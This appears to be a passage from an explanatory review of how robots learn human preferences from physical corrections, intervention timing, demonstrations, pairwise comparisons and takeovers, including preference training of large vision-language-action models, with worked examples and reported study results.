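On both tasks, the one-at-a-time rule moved the weights in the wrong direction less often. Participants thought it updated the robot more correctly and left them fewer mistakes to undo. It did not reduce the force they used or the time they spent pushing, and they felt no more successful as teachers.

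The poor result for height in the simpler task suggests a risk in the one-at-a-time rule. Suppose a person pushes the cup 0.3 closer to the table, as intended, but accidentally tilts it by 0.4. With α at 0.5, the all-at-once rule changes the table weight by 0.15 and the tilt weight by 0.2, which is partly right. The one-at-a-time rule changes only the tilt weight, so the robot learns only from the accident. Losey and colleagues think the one-at-a-time rule is more useful when people have several things to correct, which they expect to be the usual case, but their evidence comes from a task with only two.

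The person could also say what the push was for. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the same update rule with speech. A language model uses the person's words and the effect of the push to pick out the relevant features, propose a change to each one's weight and rate its own confidence. For each relevant feature, the robot takes a weighted average of the change that the push alone would cause and the change that the language model proposes, relying more on the proposal when the model's confidence is higher. The robot learns almost nothing about the other features from the push.

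Suppose the person says "closer to the table" while pressing the arm down. The push alone would raise the table weight by 0.3. If the language model outputs an increase of 0.5 and the robot averages the two, the weight rises by 0.4. If the robot cuts its learning rate for unmentioned features to a hundredth of its usual value, the accidental pull raises the other weight by at most 0.001 instead of 0.1.

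Fifteen non-experts tried the system in a driving simulator, correcting an autonomous car with a steering wheel. They found it significantly more understandable and collaborative than a version that learned from the steering alone, and it learned the intended behaviour more accurately. It also outperformed a version that learned only from what the language model proposed. Participants often gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any one feature, and in those cases the system relied more on the steering. Once again, people did not find the robot significantly more predictable.

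Spoken corrections are slower than physical ones. The delays that Abi Nader and colleagues list for recording, transcription and two calls to a language model add up to roughly 3 to 6 seconds per correction. With that delay, the robot in the Berkeley study would have moved the cup at least a fifth of the way through its 15-second movement before responding. Abi Nader and colleagues expect smaller models and faster transcription to bring the delay below a second.

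### Several pushes with one purpose

The update rule treats each push as a separate piece of evidence, but people sometimes need several pushes to make one change. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. A person who can push only one arm at a time has to redirect the first arm, which slightly squeezes or stretches the bag, then push the second arm to restore the bag's shape.

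Suppose the first push distorts the bag by 0.4 and the second removes the distortion. With α at 0.5, the first push lowers the robot's weight for keeping the bag's shape by 0.2, and the second raises it by 0.2. The updates cancel, so the robot learns nothing about the groceries from the person's effort to protect them. If it replans between the two pushes, it may even squeeze the bag harder.

Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of pushes. For each candidate θ, they add up the rewards of the paths the pushes produce, giving recent paths more weight, and subtract the effort of all the pushes. They then compare this score with the best score possible under that θ with the same number of pushes. Someone who didn't care about the bag could have reached the right side of the table with less effort by never restoring the bag's shape, so the second push is evidence against that candidate.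 Finding the best possible sequence is slow, but the robot can do it in advance for a short list of candidates.

Nine people each corrected two real arms in five trials, and the robot had to choose the right θ from three candidates. It chose correctly 82% of the time when it used the whole sequence of pushes, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated the pushes as independent, which is about chance. In an online test with 15 people, the final path was almost as informative as the sequence when there was only one robot to correct. The sequence matters most when neither a single push nor the final path can show everything the person wants.

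The short list made the problem easier than it would be in a kitchen. A robot that has to consider every combination of weights can't work out the best sequence for each one beforehand.

### When people push and when they hold back

All of these methods assume that people push the robot when it is doing something wrong and otherwise let it continue. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* describes a test of that assumption at Yale University. Sixty people each supervised an arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and they could grab the arm at any time. Half of them supervised a competent arm, programmed to succeed in 75% of its attempts, and the other half supervised one programmed to succeed in only 25%. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more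 if it succeeded, but its movements were fixed in advance and everyone received the full payment.

The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot too much and the incompetent one too little. They found the opposite.

| Type of mistake | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

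The incompetent robot was set to fail 48 times per person, and each person let about five of those failures pass. The competent robot was set to succeed 48 times per person, and each person interrupted about five of those attempts unnecessarily. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but are more lenient with an incompetent one and wait until it is clearly about to fail. Fatigue could also explain some of the missed corrections, because the incompetent robot needed three times as many.

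Bajcsy and colleagues' rule changes nothing when nobody pushes, so a missed correction does limited harm. A missed correction does more harm if the robot treats not being pushed as approval, because it would then count those five failures as successes. The noisily rational model has a related problem. It makes the chance of a push depend on how much reward the push would gain, yet people who had watched the robot do well were more likely to correct the same mistake.

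Each group of participants saw legible, predictable or deliberately misleading motion. Legible motion did not significantly change how many corrections people missed or made needlessly, although the researchers had expected it to help people judge when to step in. It had more effect on timing. With legible motion, people stepped in when the competent robot had 16% of its path left on average, compared with 4% for the incompetent robot. With predictable motion, the figures were 14% and 5%. Misleading motion produced no such difference, presumably because people can't apply a stricter standard early if they can't tell where the arm is going.

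Overall, people who put more effort into a correction placed the shape slightly more precisely, which supports the usual assumption that they trade effort against accuracy. For the incompetent robot, this link was weaker with legible motion than with predictable motion. If that robot took a hard push as a precise one, it would therefore be wrong more often when its motion was legible.

Each combination of competence and motion had only ten people. The analyses of timing and effort treated every correction as independent, although each person made dozens, so those results look more certain than they are. The analysis of missed and needless corrections is more trustworthy because it used one rate per person.

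### What the moment of a push reveals

A robot could learn from when people push it, if the timing depends on what they think of its motion. Suppose someone grabs the arm just as the mug passes the left-hand coaster on its way to the right-hand one. The timing suggests that they want the left-hand coaster, even before they move the arm. If the robot initially considers both coasters equally likely, and a push at that moment is three times as likely from someone who wants the left-hand one, the probability it assigns to that coaster rises from 50% to 75%. If the initial direction of the push is also twice as likely from someone who wants that coaster, the probability rises to 86%.

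Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this idea on 3,585 corrections from 120 people who did the same shape-sorting task. They trained a neural network to predict when people would step in, based on seven features of the arm's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal and how consistent its direction was. The network was better at predicting whether people would step in than a version that used only path efficiency, the noisily rational model's measure. It also predicted the moment they stepped in more accurately, except when the researchers considered only the earliest corrections. Removing the distance left to the goal from the features improved the network's predictions, so people may pay more attention to how the arm is moving than to how far it still has to go.

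The researchers then used the network in reverse to infer the goal from the timing of the correction. For corrections that began in the first 90% of the movement, combining the timing with where people first grasped the arm and which way they started to move it gave better estimates than either source alone. When the researchers included later corrections, grasp position and movement direction gave better estimates without the timing. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the shape very close to the correct hole.

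This limits the usefulness of timing to roughly a quarter of the corrections. A follow-up analysis of the same recordings kept only the 876 corrections that began in the first 90% of the movement. Most people waited until the arm had nearly arrived. For the early corrections, a guess could still be valuable because the robot could start to help before the person has dragged the arm all the way to the goal. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) similarly treats the start of a teleoperated intervention as a sign that a pretrained policy is becoming unreliable.

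In the follow-up, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), Wang and Fitzgerald also use what the arm was doing before the person stepped in. They turn each correction into a set of comparisons between moments. They assume that the corrected path is better than the rest of the path the robot had planned, and that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting worse before the push, either steadily or after a peak. They then train a model to give each moment a value consistent with these comparisons, without assuming that the corrected path is the best one possible.

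Wang and Fitzgerald also dropped the assumption that value is a weighted sum of features. In a weighted sum, raising the mug from 5 to 10 centimetres matters as much as raising it from 30 to 35, but a person may not mind the first change and strongly dislike the second. A small neural network can represent such a threshold. The table compares how closely the two kinds of model inferred the correct goal, with zero being a perfect match. It also gives the network's average error in predicting when the person would step in.

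| Comparisons used in training | Goal error, weighted sum | Goal error, neural network | Timing error, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected path beats planned path overall | 1.70 | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path beats planned path at each point | 1.57 | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Value falls steadily before the push | 2.10 | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Value peaks, then falls before the push | 2.57 | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

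The network inferred the goal far better than the weighted sum with every kind of comparison. People's actions after stepping in best predicted their goal, while the steady decline beforehand best predicted when they would step in. A model that combined the two did about as well on each task as the better one, and it did not do significantly worse on people whose corrections were not in its training data.

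This is fairly strong evidence against the weighted sum, at least for this task. It is weaker evidence that a robot could anticipate corrections. The forecasts used the true goal, and the test included only movements that somebody corrected. A robot at the table would have to forecast corrections without knowing which coaster the person wanted, during movements that usually need no correction. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it is unknown whether doing so would reduce how often people have to push.

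## How do demonstrations and comparisons reveal what a person prefers?

A robot can learn from a push only after it has started doing something wrong. The person at the table could teach it earlier by giving a demonstration, guiding the arm by hand or with a controller to move the mug along the whole route. The robot could instead ask for a comparison, carrying the mug along two routes and asking which one the person prefers.

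### Working backwards from a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward weights that make the demonstrated trajectories likely. Under the noisily rational model,

P(demonstration | θ) = exp(β × θ · Φ_shown) / Σ exp(β × θ · Φ)

where Φ lists a trajectory's features and the sum runs over every trajectory the person could have shown. To raise this probability, the robot works out the average features it would expect from somebody with its current weights. It then changes each weight in proportion to the gap between what the person showed and what it expected, and repeats the calculation with the new weights. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a variant of this as the most popular formulation. In that variant, each step of a demonstration depends only on what the person could have known by then.

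Suppose the person guides the mug along the low route from the first example (0.2 for height and 0.7 for closeness to the laptop), and the only alternative is the high route (0.7 and 0.2). With both weights at zero, the robot expects an average of 0.45 for each feature. The person's route is 0.25 below that average for height and 0.25 above it for closeness, so the robot lowers the height weight and raises the closeness weight by equal amounts. It correctly infers that the person dislikes height, but it also infers that they like having the mug near the laptop.

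Repeating the demonstration won't fix this. With β at 1, all three sets of weights below predict it equally well, but they lead to different behaviour when the robot has to choose between two routes at the same height.

| Weight on height | Weight on closeness to laptop | Chance of demonstrating the low route | Choice between routes of equal height |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 73% | Usually avoids the laptop |
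| −2 | 0 | 73% | No preference |
| −1 | 1 | 73% | Usually passes close to the laptop |

This ambiguity has been known since the method was introduced. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, from 2000, characterises the whole set of rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour can't identify the reward. They offer a way to resolve the ambiguity for a class of problems that resembles the noisily rational model. Noise helps because how often somebody takes the second-best option indicates how much worse they find it. But a robot can't measure such frequencies from five demonstrations.

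Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem on a real robot arm in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Fifteen people used a keyboard to show a Fetch robot how to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a box. In several cases, the robot learned to put far too much weight on avoiding the box. In a test scene where the box was closer to the robot, the arm didn't try to reach the goal.

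The demonstrations were also poor, because many participants struggled to steer the arm. Six numbers describe a mug's position and orientation, so an arm with seven joints can hold a mug in the same place with its elbow in infinitely many positions. Somebody guiding the arm by hand has to keep the mug level while keeping the elbow out of the way.

Even a skilled demonstration may not show what the person wants from a robot. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people want autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they themselves drive.

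### Asking which route is better

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) proposed using comparisons for tasks that people find hard to demonstrate. People also find it hard to rate a movement with a number. In her dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) contrasts rating the safety of a driving manoeuvre from 1 to 10 with saying which of two manoeuvres is safer.

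With only two options and β at 1, the noisily rational model becomes a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Suppose route A scores 0 for height and 0.9 for closeness to the laptop, while route B scores 1 and 0.1. The robot is evenly split between two candidate weightings, −3 for height and −1 for closeness, or −1 for height and −3 for closeness. Under the first, A is better by 2.2, so the robot predicts the answer "A" with a probability of 90%. Under the second, A is worse by 1.4, and the prediction is 20%. If the person answers "A", the belief in the first weighting becomes

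0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

If they had answered "B", it would have fallen to 11%.

An answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve a list of equally likely candidates. Ten perfect answers could therefore identify one candidate among 1,024. Real answers are noisier, so the robot's choice of questions matters a great deal.

### Choosing questions that people can answer

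Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had the robot construct pairs of trajectories for a person to compare, choosing the pair it expected to remove the most volume from the space of possible reward weights. In a driving simulation, this method converged on the right reward faster than methods that did not actively choose their comparisons or could not construct new ones.

To calculate the volume removed by an answer, the robot multiplies its belief in each candidate by the probability of that answer under the candidate, then adds up the belief lost. After "A" in the example, 55% of the belief remains, so the volume removed is 45%. Before asking the question, the robot averages this loss over the possible answers.

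This measure is flawed because belief can disappear without the robot learning anything. If A and B are identical, every candidate predicts each answer with 50% probability, so either answer removes half of the belief in every candidate and leaves their relative standing unchanged. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that no question scores higher for volume removal than one with identical options. They also give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. It offers a choice between 4.9 and 5.1, which splits the range in half, but nobody could answer the question.

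They recommend choosing questions by information gain instead:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's expected uncertainty about the answer

Both uncertainties are entropies, measured in bits. A good question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. The table compares the two uncertainties for a robot that assigns equal probability to the two weightings.

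| Question | Chance of "A" under first weighting | Chance of "A" under second weighting | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical routes | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| Routes A and B above | 90% | 20% | 0.495 | 0.40 bits |
| Routes with a clearer contrast | 99% | 1% | 0.500 | 0.92 bits |

Volume removal scores the useless question higher than the useful one and gives it the same score as the best one. It works in practice partly because the optimisation is imperfect and often gets stuck on a question that scores slightly lower but is more informative. Choosing questions by information gain takes about as much computation.

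It also provides a rule for when to stop asking. The designer assigns each question a penalty, for example for the person's time, and the robot stops when every question's penalty exceeds the information it is expected to provide. If the penalty for asking about A and B is 0.3 bits, the robot should ask once, because the expected gain is 0.40 bits. After the answer "A", repeating the question would be expected to add only 0.26 bits, so the robot should not ask it again. The rule is only as good as the penalty, though, and the mathematics does not determine how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth.

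Bıyık, Palan and colleagues found that choosing questions by information gain led to faster reward learning than volume removal in simulations of driving, tossing objects into baskets, reaching with a Fetch arm and an abstract control problem. They then asked each participant 30 questions, half from each method, in random order. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 worked with the real Fetch arm. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. Volume removal also produced more questions whose options they couldn't tell apart, although this difference was not statistically significant on the real arm. After the two simulated tasks, participants preferred the behaviour learned through information gain.

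Another way to handle hard questions is to let people answer "about equal". The model then includes a threshold for the smallest difference a person can perceive. With the threshold set to 1, as in these simulations, someone who values both routes equally answers "about equal" 46% of the time, and someone who values one route 2.2 more than the other does so 19% of the time. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they had this option.

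### One demonstration first

A robot can start with a demonstration and then use comparisons to resolve what the demonstration leaves ambiguous. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues prove that, under the noisily rational model, this order gives the robot at least as much information as the reverse. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the robot can choose better comparisons after seeing one.

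They measured the benefit with simulated users:

| Task | Questions needed after one demonstration | Questions needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a Fetch arm | 10 | 20 |

The figures show how many questions the robot needed to reach the same accuracy on each task. More demonstrations did not always help. On the Fetch task, three were worse than one, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of demonstrating that task well. Several mediocre demonstrations can make the robot confident in the wrong weights, and it then needs more questions to correct them.

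The 15 people who steered the real Fetch arm by keyboard also tried this combination. Each trained one robot with five demonstrations and another with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the second robot did the task better and preferred that way of training, but they did not find it significantly easier. Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the robot to generate each question, and one found it tricky to work out the point of the questions. The robot chose its questions by volume removal, so choosing them by information gain might have helped with the second complaint.

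### Every signal as a choice

Demonstrations and comparisons use the same formula with different sets of options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this formula to almost anything a person does around a robot. For each behaviour, their model needs the set of options the person chose from and a rule that turns each option into robot trajectories whose reward the robot can calculate. The noisily rational model then gives the probability of each choice.

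| Signal | What the person chose from | What the choice leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory they could have shown | What they would want in a different scene |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | Anything the two have in common, including whether both are bad |
| Correction | Every push they could have given | How they feel about features the push did not change |
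| Words | Every instruction the robot understands | How much each feature matters |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch or leaving the robot alone | What the robot should have done instead |

The off switch shows why the second ingredient matters. The robot can't directly calculate a reward for pressing the switch, because a press has no height or distance from the laptop. But pressing it means choosing a trajectory in which the arm stays where it is for the rest of the task over one in which it carries on. The robot can therefore infer that the person considered the rest of its plan worse than doing nothing.

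An instruction represents all the trajectories that satisfy it. A robot could satisfy "keep away from the laptop" by never moving the mug off the shelf, but somebody who wanted that would probably have said "stay there". The model can rule out this overly literal reading because it accounts for the instructions that the person could have given but didn't.

The robot can combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, provided each signal depends only on the person's reward and not on the other signals. Suppose the robot is 82% sure of the first weighting after the comparison, and the person then switches it off, which is three times as likely if the second weighting is correct. Its belief in the first weighting falls to 60%. Assuming independence is convenient but often wrong, for example when someone pushes the robot twice for the same reason.

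It is harder to know which options the person was choosing between. In a comparison the robot shows them the options, but in a demonstration it has to guess. If the person can't comfortably lift the arm above their shoulder, they may demonstrate a low route because the high one is out of reach. A robot that assumes they could have chosen the high route will wrongly infer that they dislike height.

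Jeon and colleagues also suggest learning from a person's choice of signal. If somebody switches the arm off when they could have nudged it, a nudge probably wouldn't have been enough. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose which kind of feedback to request, demonstrations worked best early on and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues recommend the same order. The approach has since spread to other signals, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses it to describe six kinds of feedback, including numerical ratings.

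### Learning without a list of features

Most of these methods start with a list of features and learn only the weights. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) instead used all three kinds of feedback to train a neural network that scores each position of the robot and the objects without a feature list.

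Their method turns every input into comparisons. It adds smooth random wobbles to a demonstrated trajectory to make alternatives, then trains a network to score the original above them. A correction should score higher than both the movement it replaced and wobbled versions of the correction. When a person compares two trajectories, the network learns only that the chosen one is better than the other, because both may be poor. The robot trains three such networks and can ask the person to compare pairs of trajectories on which the networks' scores disagree. It then calculates the best path directly, without trial and error, which would be slow or unsafe with a person in reach.

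Fifteen people, five per task, taught a seven-jointed robot arm to carry a cup low over a table, to keep its distance from them, or to scoop and pour. They used Mehta and Losey's unified method and three other methods that also started without features. Each method got six inputs, which for the unified method were two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. The unified method produced final movements closer to the ideal than two of the other methods did on all three tasks. It did better than the third, which imitated people's movements directly, only on the distance-keeping task. People rated the unified method the best learner, but no easier to teach than the others. Teaching took about 10 minutes with either the unified method or direct imitation, and more than 15 with the other two, which may have influenced people's preferences.

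A good list of features is still valuable. Mehta and Losey also tested their method against two that relied on features, using simulated teachers and a real arm, and gave each method one demonstration and 19 corrections.

| What the robot knew beforehand | Unified method against the feature-based methods |
|---|---|
| All the relevant features | Equal on height, worse than one at avoiding a laptop, worse than both at keeping a cup upright |
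| Only the distance to the goal | Better than one on height, better than both on the other tasks |
| No features | Better than both on every task |

When the laptop was missing from its list of features, one of the rival feature-based methods treated every correction as being about the distance to the goal. A designer who is confident that the list is complete should therefore use it. In a home, where the next task may involve something nobody listed, learning from scratch looks safer.

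### Saying what matters

People can explain a choice in words, which helps when a comparison doesn't reveal the reason for it. Somebody who picks route A in the earlier example might like low routes or might like having the mug near the laptop. If they add "because it's lower", the second explanation becomes much less likely. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), Basu, Singhal and Dragan combined comparisons with questions about features. Compared with using comparisons alone, the robot learned faster in simulation, and participants in a laboratory study preferred the resulting driving style.

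Recent methods let people explain their preferences in their own words. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds people's reasons to their comparisons, because a model trained on comparisons alone can learn to reward something that merely accompanies good behaviour rather than what causes it. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people also name the qualities they are comparing. A single model then scores a trajectory on whichever quality the text describes, so the designer doesn't have to choose the qualities in advance.

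Words convey amounts less well. "Keep it away from my laptop" identifies a feature but doesn't specify whether the detour should be 10 centimetres or a metre. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) therefore uses language to decide which features belong in the reward and demonstrations to set their weights. Abi Nader and colleagues similarly combine speech with pushes. In simulated driving and manipulation, their method cut the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with learning from pushes alone or combining the two by simple rules.

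### What a minute of teaching buys

If carrying the mug takes 15 seconds, as in the Berkeley experiment with pushes, watching two routes takes half a minute. Each answer gives at most one bit, so comparisons provide at most two bits per minute, or 0.8 if the person also waits 45 seconds for each question. In simulations by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, one demonstration saved 10 to 25 questions, or roughly 5 to 12 minutes of watching. A person who could guide the arm correctly at the first attempt would need about 15 seconds to give a demonstration. But a planner that knew the right reward produced the demonstrations in those simulations, so a real person's would probably save less. Corrections and spoken remarks take only a few seconds each and can come while the robot is doing useful work, though the person has to keep watching it.

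Noise in human behaviour can reverse this ranking. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when people act very suboptimally, even if β is the same for both. One likely reason is that a demonstrator has to find a good trajectory among many bad ones, whereas a person making a comparison chooses between only two, which the robot can select to be very different.

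The same work found that a robot learns better if it estimates β from real data separately for each kind of feedback, and that overestimating β can seriously harm learning. If a beginner who dislikes height demonstrates the high route by accident, a robot with β at 3 goes from 50% to 95% sure that the laptop matters most to them. With β at 0.5, it would be only 62% sure, and a couple of easy questions could still correct it.

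## How are human preferences trained into large robot models?

The methods described so far represent what a person wants as weights on features or as a small network's scores for one task. Many recent general-purpose robots run on vision-language-action models, which have no separate θ that a person's push or answer could update. Developers usually start with a vision-language model and train it on recordings of robots, often steered by people. The resulting model takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "bring the mug to the table", and outputs a chunk of actions covering the next second or two.

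The basic training method is imitation, which raises the probability of the action the demonstrator took at each recorded moment. Suppose 60 of 100 demonstrators carried the mug low and 40 carried it high. The model fits this data best if it goes low 60% of the time, whoever is sitting at the table. It doesn't explicitly represent why anyone chose either route, so it can't distinguish someone who was protecting the laptop from someone who found the low route hard to steer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *GRAPE* that demonstrations mix aims such as safety, efficiency and finishing the task, without defining any of them.

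### Ranking whole trajectories

GRAPE was an early attempt to train preferences into a robot model after it had learned by imitation. Zhang and colleagues started with OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and had it attempt each task many times. Software ranked the attempts, because having people compare them in pairs would have been slow and expensive. A vision-language model split each task into stages, and a language model wrote a formula for each stage that penalised problems such as getting too close to an obstacle. The ranking combined these penalties with whether the attempt succeeded and the probability the robot's model assigned to it. A person only had to choose the objective and adjust the penalty thresholds.

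Training then pairs the best attempts with the worst. It doesn't need a separate reward model, because it treats a change in a trajectory's probability as a sign of its reward. If R is a trajectory's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original, then

P(better trajectory preferred) = R_better^c / (R_better^c + R_worse^c)

This is the logistic comparison model again, with c controlling how far the new model may drift from the original. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the formula gives 50%. If c is 1 and training makes the low route 1.5 times as likely and the high route half as likely, the formula gives 75%. Training adjusts the model to raise this percentage across all the pairs.

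On real robots, the choice of objective made a large difference:

| Training | Collision rate | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53% | 35% | 142 |
| GRAPE, for safety | 30% | 54% | 146 |
| GRAPE, for efficiency | 58% | 52% | 126 |
| GRAPE, for task completion | 39% | 58% | 132 |

All three versions succeeded more often than the original, but the one trained for efficiency also collided slightly more often. In one test, the version trained for task completion hit an obstacle while delivering a box, while the safety version went around it. "Safety" here means not bumping into objects, and even the safest version had a collision rate of 30%, which would be unacceptable for a robot carrying hot coffee.

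### Scoring robot video

GRAPE needs new scoring formulas for each task. A general reward model instead estimates how well a robot is doing from a video of the robot and the instruction it was given. Developers can use these estimates to train robots by reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and repeats those that get more reward.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with human videos. For each frame, the model estimates how much of the task is complete and whether the robot has succeeded. It also learned to pick the better of two videos. The researchers generated these comparisons automatically, pairing successes with failures, the right task with the wrong one, and normal videos with versions that ran partly backwards. Training on comparisons made the model much better at ranking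 failed, mediocre and successful attempts in new scenes. The correlation between its ranking and the true order, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.31 to 0.54, and to 0.64 once the training data also included failed attempts.

A real arm then practised for up to 45 minutes using Robometer's scores, with people stepping in only to reset the scene. Its success rate on a one-stage task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% using scores from an earlier model, RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward rates each video from 1 to 5, and it often gave a 5 when the robot picked up the wrong object. In a simulated kitchen task, however, *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) found that RoboReward's coarse ratings worked better than a success-or-failure signal, though worse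 than methods that score every step.

Liang and colleagues report that the trained robot learned to avoid collisions, but they give no collision rate. Their comparisons also teach the model which video better completes the task, regardless of personal preference. For example, two successful deliveries of the mug, one high and one low, both count as fully complete, so training does not rank one above the other.

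### Learning from takeovers

People supply more of the training signal when they supervise a robot and take over whenever they dislike what it is doing. The simplest way to use these interventions is to train the robot to imitate what the person did, as the standard method HG-DAgger does.

*MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tries to infer why the person took over from the robot. It assumes that the existing policy already pursues a reasonable reward and that the person wants something extra, called the residual reward. If an arm already delivers mugs well but carries them too high, the robot only has to learn a weight for height.

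MEReQ learns this weight as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does, from the gap between the features of the person's movements and those expected under the current policy. After each change to the weight, it retrains the policy in simulation. It doesn't need to know the original reward, because the old policy's probabilities already reflect it. If the old policy takes the low route 20% of the time, and the residual reward is 2 higher for that route, the new odds of taking it are 0.2 × e² to 0.8, so the robot now goes low about 65% of the time.

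Chen and colleagues mainly measured how much human help the robot needed, rather than its success or collision rates. In a driving simulator, a person using their method had to provide 654 time steps of control before they were taking over less than 5% of the time. A method that inferred the whole reward from scratch needed 2,482, and one that started from the existing policy needed 1,270. When a real arm pushed a wine bottle, the figures were 423, 879 and 564, in the same order. Each figure is an average of only three trials, and the researchers told the person to prefer the right-hand lane in the simulator and pushing near the base in the bottle task.

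*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a takeover as a comparison between the person's action, which is preferred, and the action the robot was about to take, which is rejected. Training pulls the robot's actions towards the person's and away from the rejected ones, with a strength that depends on the situation. The robot also learns by reinforcement from a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

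The logistic formula for comparisons sets this strength from the value of each action, as estimated by a network that predicts future success. The target strength is 73% if the person's action is worth 1 more than the robot's, 50% if the two are equal, and 27% if the robot's is worth 1 more. This lets the robot improve beyond clumsy corrections, but it also means that a preference counts for less when following it doesn't help the robot succeed.

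After training with OHP-RL, the robot worked without help. It pressed a bell successfully in 100% of trials, pushed a ball to its target in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. The best of five other methods scored 100%, 46% and 66%. The gap on the sandbag task was wider when people's corrections only moved the arm to a safe place, without advancing the task. OHP-RL then scored 52% and the next-best method 30%. Mo and colleagues describe the learned behaviour as safer, and show the arm approaching the bell from above as people had guided it to, but they don't report how often it hit anything.

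MEReQ and OHP-RL both used much smaller networks than a vision-language-action model. Their results support these ways of interpreting an intervention, but do not yet show that the methods work in the largest models.

### The moments before a takeover

A robot arm that acts 20 times a second takes 30 actions in the 1.5 seconds its supervisor spends deciding whether to step in. The recording doesn't show which of those actions caused the problem and which were harmless. The Yale shape-sorting study found that late takeovers are common.

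MEReQ crudely labels a fixed final fraction of each stretch before a human takes over as bad, and can treat the rest as good enough to copy. This works if people always react after about the same delay. But a distracted supervisor may have missed mistakes in the "good" part, and the robot would learn to repeat them.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) ask the supervisor to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that it was too late to prevent. Their method assumes that a stretch of robot behaviour ending in a takeover was worse than one the supervisor let continue while paying at least as much attention. It then learns a penalty for each action that fits these comparisons. If the arm rises and then tilts a mug before a takeover, but rises just as far in another stretch without one, the method assigns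 most of the penalty to the tilt.

The table shows how often a simulated car crashed or left the road after training on human interventions.

| Scene | Delay-aware method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34% | 83% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 30% |
| Intersection | 40% | 44% |

The highway result is striking, but that scene also had the most data, with over 2,200 interventions. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisor's answers with rougher guesses about the delay, the highway figure rose to 58%. They also tested the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid, with a computer program as the supervisor. With equal amounts of data, plain imitation of prompt takeovers led to about a third as many failures as plain imitation of late ones. None of these tests used a physical robot.

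An operator who could see a mistake coming would correct it with less delay. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator a headset that shows the arm's next 1.5 seconds of proposed movement as a path in the space around it. The operator takes over if the path looks wrong, while the model keeps proposing movements in the background. Each proposal the operator overrides becomes the rejected option, and the movement made instead becomes the preferred one. Because both start from the same position, training doesn't require working out which earlier action caused the mistake.

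They tested the method, called PHIL, on tasks such as folding a towel and putting a carrot in a pot. After five episodes of corrections, average success for a smaller model was 70% with PHIL and 44% with HG-DAgger using ordinary, late corrections. For a vision-language-action model, it was 77% with PHIL and 58% with HG-DAgger. They measured success but not collisions.

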